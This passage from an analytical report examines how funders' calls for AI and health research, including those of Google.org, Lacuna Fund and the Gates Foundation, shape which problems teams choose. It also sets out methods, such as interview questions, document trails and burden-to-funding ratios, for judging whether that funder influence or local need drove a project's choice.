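Google noticed some of this itself, and the first lesson in its report is that machine learning is not always the right answer. Several applicants had proposed deep learning, an elaborate form of machine learning, to match people with legal advice, when simple rules could have done a similar job faster and more cheaply. Reviewers may have been right to reject such proposals, but a proposal to use simple rules would have had trouble meeting the competition's "Use of AI" criterion.

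Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, has since become more specific about the technology. According to *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, it put $30 million into a competition for projects that help governments improve public services, including health. The criteria in the call, *Google.org Impact Challenge*, favour "generative or agentic AI applications that go beyond incremental change". Generative systems produce text or images, and agentic ones carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Google.org also wanted strong partnerships with governments, which would have given the district office a better chance of being involved than in 2018, but a project that used linear regression to keep antibiotics in stock would still have been hard to justify under these criteria.

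### Eligibility: who can bring a problem, and when

UNICEF's 2019 call was for technology start-ups with a working prototype, and Lin and colleagues found no requirement in it to involve communities or specialists in the problem. A funder that requires a prototype can choose only among problems that developers have already chosen, probably with other customers in mind.

Language rules have a similar effect. Google accepted applications only in English. A third of the 2,602 proposals came from the United States and 14% from the Middle East and Africa combined. Google warned that these shares were probably unrepresentative because of the English requirement and because news of the competition had spread through local networks of nongovernmental organisations.

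Many funders ask for contact with the people a project is meant to help, but often at a late stage. Google's guide lists partners and domain experts under Feasibility, as people "needed for implementation". Lin and colleagues found that community engagement, where funders expected it at all, seldom went beyond consultation. By the implementation stage, a community health worker can ask for larger buttons on the X-ray software, but she can't choose a supply of tablets instead.

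There were exceptions. Ireland's national science funder required each team to include a "societal impact champion" to help identify the problem and advise on the solution. A call on maternal and reproductive health in sub-Saharan Africa required an expert on gender equality and encouraged teams to include local women's organisations. The Gates Foundation's 2023 call required lead investigators from LMICs and prioritised proposals that sent at least 80% of the money to institutions there. These rules change who gets the money, and the Irish one also gives someone other than the technical lead a say in choosing the problem.

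### Duration and support

The calls in the study funded projects lasting from three months to five years, with a median of 18 months. The same Gates Foundation call set the three-month limit. Three months might be long enough to test a prototype, but not to find out what a district needs and then build it.

The three calls with the longest funding periods are all for health projects and all come from the American government. One offered $32.5 million over up to five years for research hubs in Africa. The median is therefore a fair guide to the timetable that AI for social good projects often have to fit, but it does not reliably predict what a particular health team will be offered.

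A grant of one and a half years suits the pharmacist's problem poorly, because the clinics get their medicines every quarter and the grant would cover only six deliveries. If the team has no usable records and needs a full year of them to see how demand for antimalarials changes with the seasons, four deliveries will pass before it can build the forecast, leaving at most two for testing. A team that starts with a collection of labelled X-rays can produce results much sooner. Lin and colleagues recommend longer grants that pay teams to build relationships with communities before anyone defines the problem. They say building these relationships can take months or even years.

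Lin and colleagues also found little provision for the period after deployment. Google asked applicants how they would sustain their work beyond the grant, but did not say whether it might pay for this. IDRC and Sida told teams to find the money themselves. The question about maintaining and updating the model is optional in Google's guide. This probably favours problems that seem to be solved once the software is ready over those that need continuing work, such as keeping clinics stocked.

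The help that comes with a grant is mostly technical. Funders routinely offered training and computing resources, and technology companies often supplied their own products, as when Microsoft gave environmental projects time on Azure, its cloud service. None of the 35 documents mentioned training in how to work with local communities. A team in the district could get free expert advice on its model but would have to work out for itself how to learn what forty clinics want.

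### Two calls that leave more open

Climate Change AI's *Call for Proposals* (2024) offered up to $150,000 for one-year projects. The nonprofit works on climate rather than health, but its call handles the choice of tool unusually well. Applicants could use an existing algorithm, and inventing a new one did not count as a strength in itself. Teams would not be penalized for discovering halfway through that a method without AI worked better, and the funder welcomed well-tested negative results. Under a similar rule in health, a team could start with a forecasting model, find that a rule for reordering supplies did just as well, and report that.

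The eligibility rules were much less open. The principal investigator had to work at a university in one of the 38 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that includes Mexico and Colombia but no African country. Climate Change AI cited "logistical reasons", saying it could pay only institutions in those countries. Researchers elsewhere could join as co-investigators and receive any share of the money, but it had to go through the lead university. Every project except some studies of governance and impact also had to publish a dataset. Climate Change AI has no further calls planned for the programme.

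Lacuna Fund pays for machine learning datasets in poorer countries. Its *Request for Proposals* (2024), funded by Wellcome, was for datasets on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. The lead applicant had to be based in a low- or middle-income country and was the only partner that could receive funds. Applications could be in English, Spanish, French or Portuguese. Reviewers scored the "participatory approach", which meant involving local partners in strategy as well as data collection, and sharing the benefits with the community. Lacuna Fund also gave an African research centre a role in supporting the call.

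The pharmacist's problem would have fit Lacuna Fund's call, which sought datasets for "locally identified needs" and gave data for predicting shortages of antimicrobials as one example. The antimalarials, antibiotics and tuberculosis tablets missing from the district's clinics are all antimicrobials. The district could have joined with a local university or nonprofit and proposed to digitise its stock records.

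A funded team would have ended up with a dataset. Lacuna Fund also allowed teams to build a basic model alongside the data, but the grant was not for running a forecasting service, let alone delivering medicines. The fund left much of the choice to local applicants, but others had already chosen the disease area and the type of product.

### The case for a narrow call

Funders have a good reason to narrow the field. Google could support 20 of the 2,602 proposals it received, and more than 200 people reviewed them. If one reviewer scores a proposal for a van and another scores one for an X-ray reader, the results are hard to compare unless both use the same criteria. Without common criteria, grants might go to the applicants with the best contacts or the most fluent English. Published criteria also save applicants work, since a health office that wants money for a van can see from "Use of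 AI" that it should apply elsewhere.

Funders can also argue that they should stay within their competence. Google can judge a dataset and lend a team its engineers, but it has no special knowledge of how to recruit pharmacists in a rural district and would probably do it badly. Even Lin and colleagues want calls to concentrate on well-defined problems, although they don't think funders should necessarily define them.

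This is a convincing case for limiting a call, but it doesn't show that the call should be limited to one kind of tool. A funder could restrict a call to medicine shortages in three countries, accept any method, and ask reviewers to compare what each proposal would cost per day of shortage prevented at a clinic. Proposals for a van, a reorder rule and a forecasting model would then compete on the same terms. The funder would still be choosing the problem, unless health officials in those countries had picked it.

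A narrow call also does less harm when applicants can seek funding elsewhere. Lin and colleagues looked only for AI and data funding, so their study cannot show whether the same funders pay for vans and pharmacists through other programmes. Anyone criticising a particular call for leaving these out should first check whether the funder supports them elsewhere.

### Questions to put to a call

- Has the funder fixed the health problem, the tool or both, and did anyone from the countries concerned take part in that decision?
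- Would a proposal without machine learning be eligible? If not, would a simple, well-known method score as well as a new one?
- Can the organisation that has the problem apply in a language it works in and receive the money directly?
- How many of the criteria concern what happens to patients, and how many could a team meet with software that nobody uses?
- At what stage must applicants first consult patients and health workers, and can the problem still change after that?
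- Does the grant last long enough to test the tool in ordinary use, and who pays for it afterwards?
- How much of the support is cash, and how much is the funder's own product?

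## Finding out who chose a project's problem

Anyone can read a funding call, but teams usually choose their problem in private, somewhere between the day they read the call and the day they apply. Afterwards the problem tends to look like the obvious one, because the proposal has to argue that it is. To reconstruct the choice, go back to those weeks and ask:

- Who first proposed the problem?
- Which other problems did the team consider, and why did it drop them?
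- Who could have refused the project, and what would they have lost by refusing?
- What would the local organisation have done with the same amount of money and no conditions?

The submitted proposal is the easiest document to get, but it is not much help, since the team wrote it to please the funder. Drafts, emails and minutes from before the deadline are better. For the tuberculosis project in the invented district, the search might go like this:

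| Question | Where to look | What might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | The earliest dated message that names the problem | An email between two members of the university team, nine days after the call opened |
| What did they drop? | Minutes, drafts, applications to other funders | Notes from a visit to the pharmacist, with "no heading for this" in the margin |
| Who could refuse? | Letters of support, data agreements, ethics approvals | A letter from the district health officer, signed the day before the deadline |
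| What would they have done with free money? | The district's own plan and budget | A request for a second pharmacist, unfunded for three years |

This evidence would show that the pharmacist's problem was under discussion until the team compared it with the funding call. It would not prove that the foundation imposed its priorities, because the health officer might have welcomed the X-ray software.

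Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, though people may be nervous about giving them. When the anthropologist Joshua Parker Allen asked to study a research institute in Uganda, its American co-founder wanted to know whether he was interested in the donors. Two weeks later the institute turned him down, saying the research would take too much of its time. In *'The Donors are Everything'* (2025), Allen says he thinks the co-founder feared for the institute's relationships with its funders. So it makes sense to collect the documents first, then talk to several people separately, including junior staff.

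### Who proposed the problem, and what the team dropped

In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) asked organisations that had received AI for social good projects how those projects had come about. They interviewed 16 people from 15 nonprofits, international organisations and government bodies, who had worked on 14 projects in total.

One interviewee's organisation applied to a technology company for a grant and submitted several ideas. The company chose a language model for analysing policy documents, but the organisation had preferred a different idea. "The other idea was a priority," the interviewee said. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, which published a paper about its model, but the organisation never used the model.

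This is unusually good evidence of a funder's influence, because the organisation had ranked its ideas before the company chose. But the company picked from a list that the organisation had written, and the company may have thought the organisation's favourite would take more than three months. Only the interviewee's account is on record. The interviewee regarded the project as an experiment, while others in the organisation expected a finished tool that would turn documents into spreadsheets at the press of a button. Someone who interviewed only one of them would get a misleading idea of what the organisation had wanted.

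Another interviewee had started a project to build a platform for sharing data about humanitarian aid, with money from an industry organisation. The interviewee described a "perverse incentive of responding to the donor". Someone at a foundation loves the idea of a platform, so "we end up building this platform for the funder", with all the features the funder wants. The result may fail in the field because nobody else wants it in that form. Asking "who proposed the problem?" would give a reassuring but incomplete answer here, because the interviewee's organisation selected the problem but the funder had a large say in how the team formulated it.

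Seven of the 16 interviewees had started the project on their organisation's behalf. Outside technical teams had approached another five, and employers had assigned the other four to it. The phrase "the nonprofit was a partner" could describe all 16 cases, so it doesn't show who started the project.

Only two of the 16 worked in public health, one on a phone service that gives health information to mothers in India and the other on a project to estimate child malnutrition from images. Most of the rest worked on subjects such as farming, refugees and the environment, so extending the findings to health is an inference. Health charities also rely on one grant after another and on outsiders for technical skills, so they probably feel similar pressure. But a health project may need a ministry's permission and access to a hospital's patients, which gives more people a chance to object.

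The sample has other limits. Lin and colleagues wrote to 50 organisations they had found through English-language websites and reports, and 14 replied. They suspect that the projects in their sample had more money or better results than most. They did not interview the funders.

### The same doctors, two different problems

*ICTD for Healthcare in Ghana* compares two American-led projects that tried, in 2007 and 2008, to help Ghanaian doctors consult colleagues in other hospitals. The teams worked independently, and both projects predate the current interest in AI.

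A research group shared by a company and a university created the Ghana Consultation Network, with funding from the company and the American government. The group specialised in low-cost internet connections and in networks that keep working when the connection drops. It judged ideas partly by what they would contribute to computing research, and it had to produce software, working deployments and papers. It decided that poor connectivity was the main obstacle, so it built a website for medical consultations that ran on servers in the hospitals and exchanged data whenever the network allowed.

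The other project, OneTouch MedicareLine, did not involve machine learning, though the paper abbreviates its name to "ML". Its investigator came from a medical programme and arrived with a networking website for doctors already built. He gave up on it within two weeks because access to computers and the internet was too poor. After interviewing more than 30 doctors, politicians, businessmen and administrators, he decided that the main obstacle was the price of phone calls. He introduced the head of the mobile operator OneTouch to the head of the Ghana Medical Association, and together they gave doctors free calls to one another.

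Both teams had seen that doctors in Ghana had some experience with computers but did not use them much at work. The computer scientists concluded that doctors would use computers more if they had better access. The medical investigator, who was used to an American hospital where he could not get through a day without one, concluded that computers were no use for this purpose.

The teams differed in training as well as in backers, but the funding terms seem to have mattered. The medical investigator's backers did not require short-term results, which must have made it easier for him to abandon a finished product after two weeks. A team that had promised papers and software would have found that much harder.

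About 1,700 doctors joined MedicareLine, while 89 in Ghana joined the consultation network. The difference doesn't show that MedicareLine had found the "real" problem, because the teams had different ideas about whose need came first. The network's designers set out to help doctors in small district hospitals who had no specialists nearby, and it was most popular there. MedicareLine's free calls helped more doctors, most of whom worked in southern cities.

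### Who could have refused

A letter of support is the usual evidence that local people accepted a project. The strength of that evidence depends on what would have happened if they had refused to sign.

The institute that turned Allen away was one of several in Uganda that depend on foreign grants. He spent 2022 doing fieldwork in two others, both biomedical, and interviewed 70 scientists, administrators, fieldworkers and clinicians who worked with Ugandan, American or British institutions. He used pseudonyms for the people and institutes. He was studying health research in Africa and the grants that pay for it, not AI.

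One of the studies he followed, which he calls SHINe, examined HIV and social networks in a rural parish outside Mbarara. The American researcher who started it consulted local people far more than most scientists do. She lived in Uganda for a couple of years, asked villagers which issues mattered most to them, set up an advisory board and met regularly with local leaders, who had to approve each new project. On paper, this is close to what critics of foreign funding ask for.

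Yet the research assistants who had worked on the study, some for over a decade, all told Allen that it did not address the parish's main problems. "You are bringing them water, yet they needed pigs," one said. When the assistants passed on such complaints, their managers said the budget had no money for additional work. The researcher spoke of a balance between what the community wants "and what can get funded".

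The local leaders had approved the study without being paid. But a Ugandan research coordinator explained that local governments have no money, so "they cannot say 'No' to research because it brings money". Projects bring jobs, medicines and sometimes a water supply, and a village that argues about the topic might lose them all. The study team did not consult the health ministry, which would have had less to lose by objecting. Allen says teams commonly skip this consultation because funders do not reward it.

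People can refuse more easily when they control something outsiders need. One person in the 2024 interviews managed refugee data for an international organisation and was tired of companies that wanted to try out their products on refugees. The manager's rule for these companies was "don't contact me until I contact you." A ministry with good patient records, or a second donor waiting, is in a similar position. It is therefore useful to ask whoever signed the letter whether they have ever turned a project down or changed its subject, and what happened next.

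The people who approve grants could also ask communities what they want, but they seldom do. *Commissioning Development* (Saha, Bartindale and colleagues, 2022) surveyed eight decision-makers in public health nutrition in Bangladesh, including donors, government officials and staff of international nongovernmental organisations. Lin and colleagues summarise the reasons it found in their study of funding documents. Funders did not require applicants to involve communities, so there was little pressure to do it. The decision-makers also had limited access to local organisations and were too confident that they understood local conditions. Eight people in one field in one country is too small and narrow a sample to show how common this is. But some of them were government officials, which suggests that decisions made inside a country may also be made without consulting the communities they affect.

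Officials often rely on surveys to learn what people need. Saha, Lindsay and colleagues (2023), in *Benefits of Community Voice*, point out that communities may then have no part in designing the project. They cite a pilot in Rwanda that used smartphones to track children's health. Its team surveyed local people about their needs but left residents and health workers out of the design, and did not realise that discussing food was taboo there. Saha and colleagues also warn that talking about "the community" can hide disagreements among its members. When a proposal reports that the community chose the problem, it is therefore worth asking which members did.

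### What people would do with unrestricted money

Asking what an organisation would do with unrestricted money is useful, but people can answer carelessly. They may name whatever is on their mind that day or whatever they think the interviewer wants to hear. Interviewers can ask for a list with rough costs and compare it with how the organisation has spent its own income. An occasion when the organisation had to choose between its own priorities and the next grant is even better evidence.

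Allen saw such a moment in July 2022 at one of his two institutes, in Entebbe. The senior scientists had decided to reorganise it around three priorities: vaccines, viruses and non-communicable diseases. Some had argued for more social science and more work with local communities, based on what they saw as Uganda's biggest problems. Virologists and molecular biologists replied that the money was in vaccines and laboratory work. The first group found this hard to answer and won only a little money for other kinds of research.

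The managers did this to keep their institute funded, not out of indifference to Ugandans' health. Grants in global health typically last three to five years. When one ends, the institute needs another to keep its staff, and sometimes to go on treating the patients in its studies. Managers who feel responsible for their junior colleagues will therefore pick the subjects that seem most likely to attract grants. After enough such decisions, the institute considers what it can get funded before it considers what local people need to know, even though everyone involved would prefer the reverse.

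Allen acknowledges that short grants let funders move money quickly when a new disease appears, stop paying for work that is going badly and support institutions that could not administer a large grant. Funders are also under pressure. The largest is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, which provided $3.75 billion of the $9.82 billion the world spent on developing new global health technologies in 2022. It has to justify most of its budget to Congress by showing that the research serves American interests. A senior official there described it to Allen as "a science agency and not a development agency". The subject of a Ugandan project may therefore trace back to people in Washington who have never considered the project.

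In Entebbe, professional background had an influence as well as money, because the virologists were arguing for the kind of work their discipline values. Publishing has a similar effect in AI. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* that academics neglect useful projects that are hard to publish.

### When the influence runs the other way

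Local organisations often have some say in which problems they work on. After the Entebbe meeting, a Ugandan scientist told worried research assistants that they could still study what interested them, but "you need to find a way to put it in one of the ..." For example, a researcher who wants to know why patients stop taking their tablets can present the work as a study of viruses. If the funder agrees, the researcher has chosen the problem, even though the project's title reflects the funder's priorities.

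*The Elusive Model of Technology, Media, Social Development, and Financial Sustainability* (2019) describes how the team behind Mobile Vaani, a phone-based community media service in India, could not raise enough grants for community media, its own priority. The team could get grants for health and gender programmes, and because these ran on the same technology, the money also paid for improvements to the service. An outsider who looked only at the grants would have concluded that the team's main interest was health.

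Local organisations may want AI as much as their funders do. Several people in the 2024 interviews said their organisations were keen to try new technology and catch up with the private sector. Only two of the 14 projects led to a tool that people used: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform for detecting misinformation during elections. In both cases the organisation had started the project and known what it needed. Five other interviewees had also started their projects, but none of those reached deployment. These results fit the view that local choice leads to better tools, but with numbers this small, the difference between two successes out of seven and none out of the other seven could easily be chance.

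Governments can also be keen on digital technology, and a donor who proposes an app to one that is keen is hardly forcing technology on it. In *Towards sustainable ICTD in Bangladesh*, Saha, Varghese and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people who help to set nutrition strategy and found that the government had its own "digital mandate", although practice in the sector did not match it.

Recipients sometimes influence their funders' priorities. An American microbiologist told Allen that Anthony Fauci, then a senior official at the NIH, had protected the agency's budget by persuading President Trump to adopt the goal of ending HIV in the United States by 2030. Allen does not vouch for the story, but scientists clearly think such persuasion is part of the job. Ministries presumably do the same with donors, although these conversations rarely leave a public record.

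### Telling steering from agreement

A project that matches its funder's theme is consistent with all of these accounts. To tell them apart, you need to know what the team wanted before the call came out and what it does if the funder says no:

| What happened | The team's first choice before the call | What it does if the funder says no |
|---|---|---|
| The funder steered the team | A different problem | Goes back to its first choice |
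| The two agreed | The same problem | Looks for other money for the same problem |
| The team relabelled its own priority | The same work under another name | Relabels the work for the next call |
| A local body steered the funder | The same problem, in a local plan older than the funder's strategy | Takes the plan to another donor |

The last column is less reliable than the middle one, because a team may drop a problem it cares deeply about if no one else will pay, and this would look like steering. Relabelling is easiest to spot in the budget. The funder has had little influence if the title has changed but the team is hiring the same people to collect the same data, and a lot if the team has replaced its interviewers with laboratory staff.

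In Rwanda, dates show only part of who chose the problems. The country's National Health Intelligence Centre is older than Horizon1000, the Gates Foundation's programme with OpenAI, so the interest in health AI need not have come from the funders. It is harder to tell who put paperwork on the programme's list of problems, because the minister mentioned administrative work at Davos in the same month as the programme's announcement. If an older Rwandan plan ranked paperwork above malaria forecasts, that would suggest that Rwanda and the funders agreed, while the opposite ranking would suggest that the funders had influenced the order.

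Even an early record can mislead if the organisation has depended on the same funders for decades. The institute in Entebbe will train its junior staff in vaccines and viruses, and in ten years they may sincerely rank these as the top priorities. One 2024 interviewee, from a group working on Indigenous languages, described a milder version of this. The group had considered letting a university lead its grant application because universities usually win, and the interviewee said this pattern "builds into your psyche". Asking what an organisation with this history worked on before its first big grant can help, as can asking people in the same place who have never applied for one.

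A funder could collect better evidence at little cost. Before announcing a theme, it could ask all applicants which three problems they would work on if they could choose freely, without showing their answers to reviewers. It could then compare the answers with the proposals it receives. It could also follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant to see whether they kept working on the problem they had proposed.

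## Comparing what is studied with disease burden, and ruling out other causes

To find out whether researchers across a whole field are neglecting the problems that do the most harm to people's health, analysts count the papers or the money for each disease and compare the totals with disease burden. Emails and minutes can show only who chose the problem for one project. Nearly all of these comparisons are about medical research or aid in general, not AI.

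### Dividing one share by another

The basic calculation divides a disease's share of research by its share of burden. A result of 1 means the shares are equal, and a result below 1 means the disease gets less research than its burden alone would suggest.

Von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues (2015), in *Poverty-related and neglected diseases*, did this for 26 diseases of poverty. The diseases caused 13.8% of the world's burden in 2010 and received 1.34% of its spending on health research:

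1.34 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 0.10

(The rounded figures, 1.3% and 14%, give 0.09.) All other conditions together caused 86.2% of the burden and received 98.66% of the money, a ratio of 1.14. So a DALY lost to one of the 26 diseases received about a twelfth as much research money as a DALY lost to anything else.

The spending data in this comparison came from a survey that covers only diseases that mainly affect developing countries, need new medical products and offer companies too small a market. Diseases selected this way are bound to look neglected, though perhaps not by a factor of ten.

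*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* avoids this problem by counting papers on 134 diseases instead of money. Diseases that affect rich countries more heavily, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, accounted for 13% of the burden and 34% of the papers. Diseases that occur almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, accounted for 14% of the burden and 4% of the papers.

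Aid spending shows the opposite pattern. In *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease. About $332 billion went to projects aimed at particular diseases. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections received 34% of this money but caused 6% of the global disease burden. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, diabetes and cancer, received 2.5% but caused 59.5% of the burden.

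| What the analysts compared | Share of burden | Share of money or papers | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 diseases of poverty | 13.8% | 1.34% of research spending | 0.10 | von Philipsborn and colleagues |
| Diseases found almost only in poorer countries | 14% | 4% of papers | 0.3 | *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* |
| Diseases heavier in rich countries | 13% | 34% of papers | 2.6 | *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* |
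| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 6% | 34% of disease-specific aid | 5.7 | Stürenburg and colleagues |
| Noncommunicable diseases | 59.5% | 2.5% of disease-specific aid | 0.04 | Stürenburg and colleagues |

The infections of the poor seem neglected if you look only at research funding, but they seem to be donors' main focus if you look only at aid. Health AI in poor countries draws on both research and aid money, so neither one's ratio of funding to disease burden applies to it.

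A low ratio also doesn't prove that anyone spent the money badly. Stürenburg and colleagues point out that donors may be trying to stop contagion, and that the study's data leave out what governments and households pay themselves. A country that treats heart disease from its own budget might sensibly ask donors for help with HIV. HIV aid does mostly go to the countries with the highest HIV burden. The rank correlation between HIV burden and HIV aid per person was 0.71, where 1 would mean that countries come in the same order on both lists. Exceptions among the least developed countries include the Central African Republic, which is at the 90th percentile for HIV burden but only the 52nd for HIV aid.

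The model could label a project "General Health" if it did not belong to any one disease, and the comparison leaves those projects out. This matters to the pharmacist in the invented district, because a grant to keep forty clinics stocked with every kind of medicine would probably have been given that label.

### Elasticity: does research follow burden?

Unlike a ratio, which describes one moment, elasticity measures how research output varies with burden. It is the percentage difference in output associated with a 1% difference in burden. If the elasticity is 0.5, a disease with a 10% higher burden gets about 5% more papers. If it is 0, the number of papers does not vary with burden.

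The two measures can give different results. Suppose a country publishes 10 papers a year on a disease that would get 100 if papers matched burden. The burden then rises by 10%, and researchers publish 11 papers. The elasticity is 1, so research has kept pace with the rise, but the disease still gets only a tenth of the papers that would match its burden.

In *Geography of Medical Knowledge*, Zhou, Garg and Fetzer estimated the elasticity of countries' research with respect to disease burden at home from more than 300,000 articles in general medical journals. They used a language model to identify the disease and country from each title and abstract, then matched these to burden figures for 1990 to 2021. The elasticity more than doubled over the period. It is still higher in richer countries, and the supplement to a fuller version of the work, *Medical research responds better to disease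 burden and health shocks*, reports a correlation of 0.43 between a country's elasticity and its income per person.

In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) linked 8.6 million papers to two decades of disease burden data. They found that research had come to match burden more closely, mainly because communicable diseases declined in some regions, while scientists had hardly changed what they studied. According to Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research*, the gap between research and burden shrank by about 75% for communicable diseases and grew by 25% for noncommunicable ones. Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the overall gap to widen by a third over the next twenty years unless somebody acts.

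Both teams could be right. An elasticity estimated for each year compares diseases and countries within that year, so it can rise because the burden has shifted towards diseases that scientists already studied. The teams also used different samples, and general medical journals may follow the news more closely than specialist ones. Before taking credit for a closer match between its grants and the burden of disease, a funder should check whether the grants or the burden changed.

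### Philanthropic money and the diseases of poorer countries

The evidence at the level of diseases mostly contradicts the simplest criticism of foreign funders, which is that they pull research away from the diseases that poor countries suffer from.

In *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, Zhou and colleagues sorted funders by type and found that philanthropic foundations give disproportionate support to research on diseases of lower-income regions. Companies concentrate on chronic conditions, and public agencies fall in between. When the team removed philanthropy-funded papers, the growth in responsiveness in lower-income countries fell by nearly 40%, according to the abstract.

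That figure describes a reduction in the growth of responsiveness, whereas Zhou (2025), in *How can we … use LLMs to understand whether disease research happens*, describes a 38% fall in responsiveness itself, which would be a larger effect. For example, if the elasticity in a poor country rose from 0.10 to 0.20, 40% less growth without philanthropy would leave it at 0.16, which is only a fifth lower. The abstract's version is safer to use.

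The finding has weaknesses too. Only 10.4% of the papers had funder information, and the language model classified each funder by its name alone. Removing a foundation's papers from the dataset also doesn't show what would have happened without the foundation, because some of the researchers would have found other money. In the most recent version, *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?*, Zhou, Garg and Fetzer (2026) say only that the mix of funders is "strongly associated" with how research adjusts, and they credit government funding as well as philanthropy.

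Africa is a better place to test the charge, because so much of the research there depends on outsiders. Confraria and Wang (2020), in *Medical research versus disease burden in Africa*, collected nearly 60,000 papers with at least one author at an African institution and recorded which funders the authors thanked. They compared each region with the world average. If malaria makes up 20% of a region's papers but 2% of the world's, the region specialises in malaria research. The same calculation with DALYs shows whether its malaria burden is unusually heavy.

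In Eastern, Southern, and West and Central Africa, foreign public agencies and philanthropies put relatively more money into diseases with a relatively high local burden. The match between research and burden was closest in Eastern Africa, which relied most on foreign funders. Papers that named no funder showed no clear link with burden once Confraria and Wang accounted for the region's earlier research topics. They conclude that African researchers can join global networks and still work on local diseases.

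This is strong evidence against the simple charge. It is less relevant to the complaint in the invented district, where everyone agreed that tuberculosis mattered and the question was whether to spend money on diagnosis or on tablets. A funder can choose the right disease and still fund the wrong work on it. Confraria and Wang could tell which disease a paper was about, but not whether the research was meant to develop a vaccine or work out how to deliver one. They warn that international funding concentrates on biomedical science more than on health systems research.

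### What is known about health AI

According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026), Cleland and colleagues searched four databases for studies of AI in eye care published since 2008. They kept 6,362 papers and compared the countries they came from with where blindness is most common and eye specialists work. China produced 28.7% of the papers and the United States 19.3%. Most of the research came from countries with more specialists, while many countries with a lot of blindness produced little.

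The paper, published in *NEJM AI*, is a good guide to who does the research, but it doesn't show who paid for it or where anyone uses the tools. The researchers call their findings a warning rather than evidence that AI has made inequality worse. The results also complicate any claim about "LMICs", because China and India, which both counted as LMICs for most of the period, together published 35% of the papers. The gap is between countries with a research base and those without one, and a large middle-income country can be on either side.

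A country's wealth seems to affect how much it publishes on AI across medicine as a whole. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* finds that countries with stronger economies publish more, though Pakistan, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia do well for their means. Poorer countries also depend more on international funding. *Analysis of funding landscape for health policy and systems research*, which covers the Eastern Mediterranean and is not about AI, found that 87% of papers from low-income countries drew on international funding, compared with 16% of those from high-income countries.

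No study found so far links health AI papers from LMICs to their funders and then to local disease burden, as Confraria and Wang did for African medicine. The nearest is *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature*, which recorded each paper's funder where it was given but covered only papers about fairness. A broader study would take fairly little work, since many papers name their funders and language models can now sort papers by disease. It would also need to label each paper by type of problem, so that diagnosis and supply were counted separately.

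### Telling a funder's influence from local need

Even with that study, a match between funding and projects would not show whether teams chose problems because of the funding or the need. Telling these apart is easier in cases where funding priorities and need differ.

Imagine a country with 40 health problems, ten in each cell of this table, and 46 machine learning projects:

| | High local need | Low local need |
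|---|---|---|
| Funders have a call for it | 30 projects: money and need both explain them | 12 projects: money explains them, need does not |
| Funders have no call for it | 3 projects: need explains them, money does not | 1 project: neither explains it |

The 30 projects in the top left fit both explanations, so they don't help to tell them apart. The useful comparison is between the cell with 12 projects and the cell with 3. If teams mainly followed need, the cell with 3 would have more projects than the cell with 12.

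Because philanthropies lean towards the diseases of poorer regions, a lot of real research belongs in the top left, which is one reason the argument is so hard to settle. Northern Africa is an exception. Its people suffer mostly from conditions common in rich countries, such as heart disease, but its researchers do a lot of work on infections such as hepatitis and tuberculosis. Foreign public agencies and philanthropies put relatively more money there into diseases with a relatively low local burden. This pattern looks like the one in the table's 12 projects.

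This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. About 63% of the Northern African papers named no funder. Confraria and Wang also suggest that the work may be useful to the region's neighbours, who carry a much heavier burden of these diseases. And past research influences later research everywhere, so a laboratory that studies parasites this year will probably study them next year, whoever pays. The correlation between what African regions specialised in during 2006–2010 and during 2011–2015 was about 0.98.

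Researchers in rich countries are also slow to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* uses data on targeted calls from the NIH and estimates that it takes substantial funding to get a scientist to work on even slightly different topics. So funders may influence a field less by getting researchers to switch topics than by choosing which specialists to support. The 12 projects could all come from teams that always wanted to do that work, while teams with other interests closed or moved abroad. Machine learning teams may switch more easily than biologists, since the same methods work on many kinds of data, but that is a guess.

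Someone also has to decide which column a problem belongs in. Majumdar and colleagues heard from a researcher who had proposed AI for wildlife conservation. A senior official thought the idea was awesome, but the rangers wanted better shoes and better guns. The official and the rangers would have put the project in different columns, so it is best to assign problems to columns before looking at the projects, using a ranking made before the call for proposals.

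### Other reasons for choosing a problem

The funder may not be the reason a team chose a project in the top right of the table. Teams could prefer a low-need problem because the data are ready, it suits image models, it is easy to publish or companies like it.

The availability of data is the most obvious reason. Between March and August 2025, Majumdar and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers who work on AI for social impact, mostly at universities in rich countries. The participants discussed 33 projects, some of them in health, and the authors added five of their own. One participant's team spent about half a year working out which data a partner organisation held, then found that it had never collected what they needed. Another team spent a year persuading a partner to share data and had to send a student there as an intern. After that, a team might well start with the datasets that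 exist and look for a problem to match.

However, the availability of data is not always a separate explanation from funding, because funders pay for datasets too. Suppose a foundation pays for a collection of labelled X-rays, and three years later a team with no connection to the foundation picks tuberculosis because the X-rays are available. An analyst who adjusted for the available data would conclude that the foundation had no influence, even though it had influenced the choice by funding the X-rays. Analysts therefore need to know who paid for each dataset and when.

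Suitability for image models may explain much of what gets studied. Eye specialists work from photographs of the retina, and tuberculosis can be detected on X-rays, so both suit image models whoever is paying. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* reports that India has the lowest proportion of papers on medical imaging among the ten leading countries, which is a small hint that the effect varies by country. A proper test would be to check whether teams still crowd into imaging when funding calls leave the method open. If they do, funders' themes are not the main cause.

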